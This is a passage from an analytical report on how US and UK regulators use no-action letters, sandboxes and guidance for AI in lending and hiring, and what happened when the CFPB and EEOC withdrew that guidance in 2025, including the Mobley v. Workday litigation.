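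The bureau did not quote the statements when it announced the termination, so outsiders cannot judge how misleading they were. A sandbox approval is a finding that part of a product complies with the law. A company could truthfully advertise that finding, but customers might take it to mean that the product is a good deal. Stephen Middlebrook, a Washington lawyer, told Payments Dive that regulators don't want such schemes "turned into advertising slogans and marketing campaigns".

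The evidence on Upstart is thinner, because the bureau cited only one Harvard Business School paper to support its claim that outsiders had read the company's letter as an endorsement. Such advertising misleads customers but doesn't necessarily change the agency's decisions. It would contribute to capture if an agency became reluctant to act against a firm it had publicly backed, but the bureau was willing to act against Payactiv.

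### Why the CFPB ended its schemes in 2022

In May 2022, under its director Rohit Chopra, the CFPB replaced its Office of Innovation, which had mainly processed applications from individual companies, with an Office of Competition and Innovation. In its announcement, the bureau concluded that the no-action letter and sandbox schemes had "proved to be ineffective" and that some participants had publicly claimed benefits it had expressly not given them. It encouraged companies to petition for clearer rules instead, so that its actions would apply to every firm in the market.

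The schemes did not close at once. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB states that it did not scrap no action letter* (2022) reports that, after a law firm's blog treated them as finished, the bureau said it had not scrapped them. It ended them on 30 September, when its authorisation under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs the forms agencies ask the public to fill in, was about to expire. In the CFPB's *Statement on Competition and Innovation* (2022), Chopra said the bureau was not renewing the authorisation mainly because the schemes had not advanced their aim of encouraging innovation that benefits consumers, and because they fell short on transparency and on participation by outside groups. He also wanted to save staff resources.

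The statement contains no figures or evaluation. The bureau named Upstart and Payactiv as its examples more than two years later, in the January 2025 policies. Both documents date from Chopra's time as director. He had inherited the schemes from a predecessor with very different views, so the documents give one side's account. Banking Dive reports that firms seldom used the sandbox, which supports the charge of ineffectiveness. Low use also makes it unlikely that the scheme distorted the wider market much, although it may have helped the few firms that used it.

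### The safeguards of January 2025

When the bureau revived no-action letters and sandbox approvals, it attached the same main conditions to both. Each condition addressed a particular problem but left a gap.

| Condition | Problem it addressed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Generally no applications through former bureau attorneys acting as outside counsel | Personal connections | Attorneys on the firm's own staff, and former officials who are not attorneys |
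| No firms with a federal consumer-law enforcement action in the past five years, or under investigation | Special treatment for firms with bad records | New firms, which have no record to check |
| Applications posted online for 60 days of public comment | Private negotiation | Details the firm can keep confidential |
| Competitors invited to apply, and no approval for one firm alone | A head start for the firm that asked | Competitors that can't afford to apply |
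| Protection ends automatically if the product materially changes | Terms agreed for one product protecting another | Descriptions loose enough to fit almost any version |
| No advertising of the letter or approval | Implied endorsement | Press coverage, since the bureau publishes its letters |

Public comment was probably the most valuable of these. The groups that opposed Payactiv's approval wrote ten months after the bureau granted it. Under the new conditions, they could have objected beforehand, when the bureau could still have changed the terms or refused approval.

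The enforcement condition would have excluded some very large applicants. Bank of America received a letter in 2020, but the bureau penalised it in 2023 over fees and accounts opened without customers' consent, so it could not have applied in 2025.

The ban on former bureau attorneys drew the sharpest criticism. Richard Horn, a former senior counsel at the bureau who now runs a law firm, told National Mortgage News that it was "most likely illegal" and might violate the Constitution. Horn had a personal stake, since the ban would have kept him from representing applicants, but the bureau had offered little analysis to support the ban. The ban also favoured large companies because it did not cover attorneys on a firm's own staff, and large companies can afford to hire one full time.

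The conditions lasted four months, until the bureau withdrew both policies and its other guidance in a notice in the Federal Register (2025) on 12 May 2025. It said that it might reissue some documents after a review. The application procedure described earlier for our lender is therefore part of a withdrawn policy. The January policies expressly left the bureau free to help firms in other ways, so it may still be able to issue letters, but the withdrawn safeguards would no longer apply to them.

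### Ministers who want growth

An agency can favor firms even if no firm pressures it. DSIT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026) reports that British ministers wrote to 19 regulators on 28 January 2026, including the FCA, the Information Commissioner's Office and the inspectors of schools and hospitals. In the template letter (Kendall and Kyle, 2026, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*), the technology and business secretaries asked each regulator for a plan by May. They suggested steps including guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, sandboxes where uncertainty holds firms back, and approval procedures for products that keep changing after approval. Such procedures could help with the problem that ended Upstart's no-action letter.

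The ministers also asked for a yearly report on how each regulator's approach "has enabled innovation and growth driven by AI", with "transparent metrics". They set no target for the number of firms helped. But a regulator can easily count sandbox places and pieces of advice, while nobody records which borrowers a better check would have protected. The ministers wrote that adoption depends on public confidence in AI's safety, but they did not ask for a measure of harm.

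If the FCA admitted our lender's credit model to a test, it could count the test in that year's figures, but any unfair refusals of credit might come to light much later, if at all. The FCA's finding that most past sandbox participants were still in business also doesn't measure this kind of harm.

The replies were cautious. Breeden and Woods proposed to report through the PRA's existing annual documents and tied growth to protecting the financial system. The ICO (2026) promised regulatory certainty and more work on consumers' trust. The letters are strong evidence of government pressure, but no one has yet shown that a regulator changed a decision because of them. Elected ministers are entitled to ask regulators to consider growth, so this is capture only if firms are steering the ministers, and we can't tell that from the letters.

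### What research on AI rulemaking can show

Tran and colleagues looked for *information capture*, in which firms gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they supply. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

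The study measured what commenters submitted, not whether it persuaded agencies. Counting sources also gives little weight to a firm's uncited statements about its own system, which may be the ones a regulator cannot check. The researchers removed 10,452 of the 13,698 comments they gathered for being too short, and about 80 percent of the removed comments came from individuals. Above all, public comments leave a record that anyone can study, while meetings about a letter or a sandbox test usually don't.

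Supporters of soft law can point out that firms lobby over binding rules too. Tran and colleagues summarise research by Susan Yackee and others which found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. A study of 854 federal rules found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the places where they cited a comment, so citations are a poor measure of influence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that capture can happen without corruption, and that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies would also press a central AI regulator to protect their interests. Firms in the same industry can also want opposite things, as lenders did when the CFPB dropped disparate impact from its credit rule.

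### Contact as a source of expertise

Regulators also need contact with firms to do their work. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, argue that lawmakers cannot settle beforehand what general duties, such as those in the EU's AI Act, mean for a particular system. Developers, auditors and authorities have to work that out on real cases, and a sandbox gives them a place to do it. Evidence from the sandbox can pass through national authorities and the EU's AI Office to the European Commission, which can amend the detailed rules. If regulators fix a technical test too early, they may not find out that it was the wrong one.

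The argument is theoretical, and the risk of capture remains. Some of the authorities that advise firms also enforce the Act and pass evidence to higher authorities, and participating firms produce most of that evidence. Letting outside researchers and consumer groups examine the results would reduce the imbalance.

The other main reply is that open guidance helps firms that cannot afford advice. Parrillo found that companies with good contacts tend to get better answers before an agency publishes its view. Published guidance gives a ten-person lender the same text as a national bank, though the bank still has more people to interpret it.

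### Exposure compared

The instruments differ in whether a single firm benefits, whether that firm frames the question, and whether outsiders can object in time. The ratings below are judgements based on these features, since no study has measured capture across the instruments.

| Instrument | Who frames it | What outsiders usually see beforehand | Who benefits | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
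| Technical assistance | Agency staff, often after questions from firms | Nothing | Everyone who reads it | Low, because it promises nothing |
| Guidance document | The agency, with help from firms it knows | Sometimes a draft | Everyone it covers | Moderate |
| Advisory opinion | The firm that asks | Usually nothing | The asker and firms with the same facts | Moderate, and higher where it gives a legal defence |
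| No-action letter | The applicant | Nothing, unless the agency posts the application | One firm | High |
| Sandbox under existing law | The applicant and a case officer | Little about each test | The selected firms | Moderate to high |
| Sandbox with waivers | The applicant, which may propose its own substitute rule | Depends on the scheme | The selected firms | Highest |
| Binding rule | The agency, under pressure from every side | The proposal and the comments | Everyone it covers | Moderate, but a captured rule is hard to undo |

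The sandbox ratings depend on how the sandbox is designed. Companies that supply a scheme's computing power or AI models can gain customers from it, and the waiver bills before Congress would make it easier for an overworked agency to approve a waiver than to refuse one.

An agency can reduce the risk of capture and unequal access from a no-action letter by publishing its answer as an opinion that any firm with the same facts may use, as the CFPB did for some wage advances in 2020. But fewer firms may then request an answer, because the first firm to ask pays the lawyers and its competitors get the answer free.

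## What happens when guidance is withdrawn, copied by others or turned into rules

An agency that can issue guidance without public comment can usually withdraw it without public comment too. Between January and May 2025, the EEOC, the Labor Department and the CFPB withdrew most of what they had published about AI in hiring and lending. Firms that had followed the guidance still had to obey the same statutes and, in some states, new ones.

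### How the documents disappeared

The EEOC took its AI documents off its website on 27 January 2025. Besides the two on hiring software, Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* lists a fact sheet on wearable devices that the commission had published the month before. The Labor Department removed a bulletin on how wage and leave law applies to AI, best practices for developers and employers, and its AI guidance for federal contractors.

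President Trump had just told agencies to review what they had done under President Biden's AI order of October 2023. The Labor Department's documents all came after that order, but the EEOC's documents on hiring software, from May 2022 and May 2023, predate it, so the commission's new leadership seems to have removed them by choice. National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* reports that in March 2026 the site had dead links and one surviving page with little on it but a YouTube video.

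The EEOC's enforcement plan for 2024 to 2028, which made AI in hiring a priority, lasted longer than documents that could be withdrawn without a vote. Only a quorum of commissioners could change it, so it was still online in March 2026. By July the commission had issued a new plan that relies on disparate impact as little as possible, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026).

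The CFPB was more open about it. On 12 May 2025 it published a notice, CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), that named all 67 documents. Three of them are circulars about AI: 2022-03 and 2023-03, on the reasons lenders give rejected applicants, and 2024-06, on algorithmic scores that employers buy to make decisions about workers. The bureau gave three reasons:

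- It wanted to issue guidance only where guidance is necessary and reduces the burden on firms.
- It was cutting its own enforcement to what statutes require, so it had no pressing need for documents that interpret the law.
- It saw no reliance worth protecting, since firms know that guidance is generally not binding.

These reasons fit the AI circulars poorly. The 2022 circular mostly restated a regulation that is still in force, so withdrawing it lifted little burden. The bureau justified doing less enforcement by pointing out that states can also enforce federal consumer finance law, but in the same notice it withdrew its 2022 interpretation of their authority to do so. Some of the withdrawn advisory opinions had also given firms a legal defence for relying on them, which Congress wrote into the statutes.

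The mass withdrawal also left some firms without an answer on whether certain wage advances are credit. In 2020 the bureau issued an opinion that they were not, and in January 2025 it rescinded that opinion. In May it withdrew both the opinion and the rescission. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025) notes that a 2024 proposal to treat wage advances as credit was still pending, and that at least 33 other guidance documents remained in place.

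### What withdrawal changes for a firm

Withdrawing the guidance did not change the statutes. In January 2025 Joseph Lockinger, who represents employers, said that the agencies' documents had largely told employers that existing law applies to AI tools, and it still does (Cullen (2025), in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*). When guidance is withdrawn, a firm loses any good-faith defence it provided for later decisions, but the EEOC's AI documents had never offered one.

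The bigger change is in enforcement. In September 2025 an EEOC memorandum directed staff to close charges based on disparate impact. A former Amazon delivery driver then sued the commission for dropping her complaint that strict delivery quotas in effect denied drivers bathroom breaks, which hurt women more. In *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), Seyfarth doubts that a single plaintiff will change the commission's priorities. Federal suits over AI were already rare. The firm writes that the EEOC had never sued an employer over its use of AI, even before the policy change. The commission's iTutorGroup case concerned a programmed age limit rather than AI.

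Our lender's legal exposure outlasts any one administration's policy, because an applicant it turns down in 2026 can sue under the credit statute until 2031, when a different president will be in office.

Nobody appears to have surveyed firms on whether they kept testing after the withdrawals, so the evidence consists of lawyers' advice and companies' own statements. Cooley told clients to continue their AI compliance programs, and Adam Forman, another lawyer for employers, suggested continuing to consult the withdrawn documents. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Workday, the hiring-software company Derek Mobley is suing, said in June 2026 that it "rigorously" tests its products for harm to protected groups. That statement comes from a defendant and included no test results. In contrast, two companies that test credit models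 allege that clients cut spending after the CFPB changed Regulation B. Both accounts could be true, because a vendor facing a nationwide lawsuit has reasons to test that a lender no longer subject to the effects test may lack.

Testing could also become harder because employers may lack the data. They have collected applicants' race and sex largely because federal rules require them to keep records and report on their workforce. Seyfarth notes that the EEOC plans to repeal both requirements. Without those records, an employer cannot calculate selection rates by race or sex, so it could not make the comparison described in the withdrawn 2023 document.

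### States that took up similar positions

Many lawyers predicted in early 2025 that the states would fill the gap, and on paper they have.

| State | When a hiring tool breaks the law | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| California (rules, October 2025) | When it discriminates, whether by intent or by effect | Vendors can be liable as the employer's agents; employers keep records for four years; bias tests count as evidence |
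| Illinois (statute, January 2026) | When it has the effect of discriminating | Employers must tell applicants that they use AI; penalties reach $70,000 per violation for repeat offenders |
| Texas (statute, January 2026) | When someone develops or uses it with intent to discriminate | Disparate impact alone does not prove intent |
| Colorado (statute as passed in 2024) | When the employer fails to take reasonable care against discrimination | Following a voluntary federal framework is a defence |

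The states do not seem to have been stepping in for the EEOC, because their work began before it removed any guidance. Colorado and Illinois had passed their laws in 2024, and California was already well into its rulemaking. Texas legislators also had a bill close to Colorado's by then, but the version they passed in 2025 uses the narrower test that the federal government now prefers. The states' laws resemble the EEOC's old position mainly because both grew out of the same rise in concern about AI.

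Attorneys general and insurance regulators have relied more on soft law. The Massachusetts attorney general published an advisory in 2024 on how the state's consumer and discrimination laws apply to AI. In July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, the state announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. It alleged that Earnest had failed to test its underwriting model for disparate impact and had given rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. The CFPB had shared these concerns, and a lender that kept following the withdrawn circulars would have been in a better position than one that stopped.

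The national association of state insurance commissioners adopted a model bulletin in December 2023 that asks insurers to keep a written program for their AI systems, test them for errors and unfair discrimination, check their vendors, and expect questions about all of this in examinations. About half the states had issued it by the end of 2025. This guidance is unusually hard to withdraw because each commissioner would have to do it separately. It also applies to companies that examiners visit, and Parrillo's interviews suggest that guidance works best with such companies.

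State laws protect people only to the extent that they are enforced, though. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported on how New York City enforces its law on audits of hiring tools. The city had received two complaints in two years, but the state's auditors checked 32 employers' websites and found at least 17 possible violations that the city had missed, National Law Review reports. The federal government is also fighting some state laws. In spring 2026 the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's. A department official said that such laws force AI models to "produce false results", according to Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update* (2026).

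### What judges do with an agency's view

*Mobley v. Workday* is the best test so far of whether an agency's view survives a change of government. In April 2024 the EEOC filed a brief backing Mobley's theories for suing Workday rather than the employers that used its software. That July Judge Rita Lin departed from the commission on one theory. She dismissed the claim that Workday was an "employment agency" because, according to Seyfarth, she found no support for the allegation that it recruited workers for employers. But she let Mobley argue that Workday was the employers' "agent", since its software allegedly helped decide whom to reject.

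The EEOC removed its AI documents six months later. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that this doesn't affect the agent theory, because it rests on the statute. Title VII defines an employer to include "any agent" of one but doesn't define "agent". The Supreme Court gives such undefined words their common-law meaning, which here is someone who acts on another's behalf and subject to the other's control. Control is harder to establish because an employer can't see how the software scores people. Chang argues that a right to control is enough even if the employer seldom uses it, and that employers can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract.

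The argument that the theory survives is convincing, but it is less helpful in deciding whether Workday was a particular employer's agent for a particular job, which is now the company's main point.

The age claim did involve deference. Two federal appeals courts have ruled that the age discrimination statute does not let job applicants sue over unintended effects, but a California federal court decided the opposite in 2017. Workday argued that the 2017 decision depended on *Chevron* and no longer held once *Chevron* was overruled. In March 2026 Lin disagreed. She added that the EEOC's long-standing reading of the statute was persuasive under *Skidmore* anyway, HR Dive (2026) reports. The EEOC's 2023 document on hiring software was online for only twenty months, so a judge who values consistency would probably give it less weight.

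In June 2026 Lin also allowed a claim that Workday's software treats signs such as gaps in a person's work history as proxies for disability. The EEOC's withdrawn 2022 document had advised employers to ask vendors about this kind of problem. The plaintiffs had to rewrite the claim before Lin allowed it, because their first version gave no facts about how the software did this.

On 10 November Workday asked the judge to refuse to certify classes that could include millions of applicants, and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which works from the filings, reports that the hearing is set for 9 March 2027. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that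 had turned on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds because people join such a suit after employers turn them down, so they will report rejections from both kinds of employer whatever the software does. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants got through with the feature on and off. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include applicants' ages.

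Lending has no equally prominent case. In January 2025 the CFPB published a compendium of its recent guidance, written partly for judges, and predicted that its reasoning would be "durable". Four months later new leaders withdrew much of the guidance. In the withdrawal notice the CFPB criticised two of its past opinions, neither of them about AI. But NCLC points out that courts still occasionally cite an FTC commentary on credit reporting that the commission withdrew in 2011.

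### From guidance to binding rules

Guidance on computer models has become binding law at least once. Lenders use automated valuation models to estimate what a home is worth. In 2010 the bank regulators advised banks on how to check these models, and Congress ordered a binding rule the same year. Six agencies finished it in 2024, and it took effect in October 2025. It requires lenders to have policies for protecting against manipulated data, testing random samples, avoiding conflicts of interest and complying with discrimination law. It leaves the details to each lender, so it is not much more precise than the 2010 guidance.

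A legislature can also give guidance legal force by referring to it. Under Colorado's law as passed, a company can use as a defence that it follows the voluntary framework for managing AI risk published by NIST, the federal standards institute. Companies can still ignore the framework, but they lose some protection if they do, and NIST can change what qualifies for that protection by revising the framework without a vote by legislators.

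Elsewhere, guidance has taken the place of a rule that was never adopted. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule for brokers and advisers whose predictive software steers customers toward choices that profit the firm, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Brokers still have a 2024 notice from their industry regulator, FINRA, which reminds them that existing rules cover generative AI but doesn't explain how to handle that conflict of interest. Banks have been in a similar position with generative AI since the agencies replaced SR 11-7.

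Federal agencies are turning the new policy against disparate impact into rules. Besides the CFPB's change to Regulation B, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations for recipients of federal money in December 2025, as Chang notes. The Labor Department did the same in July 2026, HR Dive reports. The federal personnel office, OPM, deleted references to the 1978 hiring guidelines from its regulations. A future EEOC chair could quickly put the AI documents back online, but restoring the effects test in Regulation B would probably take a new rulemaking, unless a court restores it first.

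### Whiplash or accountability

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who used to represent employers, told Cullen that companies build their policies on informal guidance and "aren't used to experiencing whiplash like this". Some industry lawyers also complain of uncertainty, including Kolodziej and Chastain (2025) in *CFPB's Guidance Withdrawal Deepens Industry Uncertainty*. Morgan Lewis thought many of the withdrawn documents had gone too far, but regretted losing an opinion on refinanced student loans that lenders had asked for.

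The effect of reversing guidance depends on who else might hold a lender to account. Suppose a testing system costs our lender $2 million and is worth $600,000 a year in avoided trouble while regulators care about the results. Over eight years it is worth $4.8 million. If regulators lose interest after three years, it is worth only $1.8 million, and a lender that expects this won't build it. But if pressure from state attorneys general and private plaintiffs preserves half the yearly value for the other five years, the total is $3.3 million and the system is still worth building. These figures are invented, but they suggest that reversals discourage testing most where federal guidance was the only pressure to test, as it may have been for some online lenders.

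Defenders answer that voters chose a different policy. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, said in January 2026 that "elections have consequences" (Cullen (2026), in *EEOC Chair Defends Revamp*). This is a fair reply to critics who liked how easily the previous leadership issued guidance. Burrows published both of the EEOC's hiring documents without a commission vote, so those critics can hardly insist that her successor needed one to remove them.

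The reply works better for reversals that an agency announces and explains, because voters can hold a government to account only for changes they can find out about. The CFPB took comments before it changed Regulation B, and in May 2025 it at least published a list of the guidance it was withdrawing and its reasons. The EEOC let its web pages stop working, so an employer that had bookmarked the 2023 document got an error message with no explanation. On the day Lucas made that remark, the commission also voted two to one to end each commissioner's guaranteed right to call for a discussion of policy changes. The chair can now refuse a request for a public meeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Gives Chair Power to Deny Policy Shift Meeting Requests* (2026).
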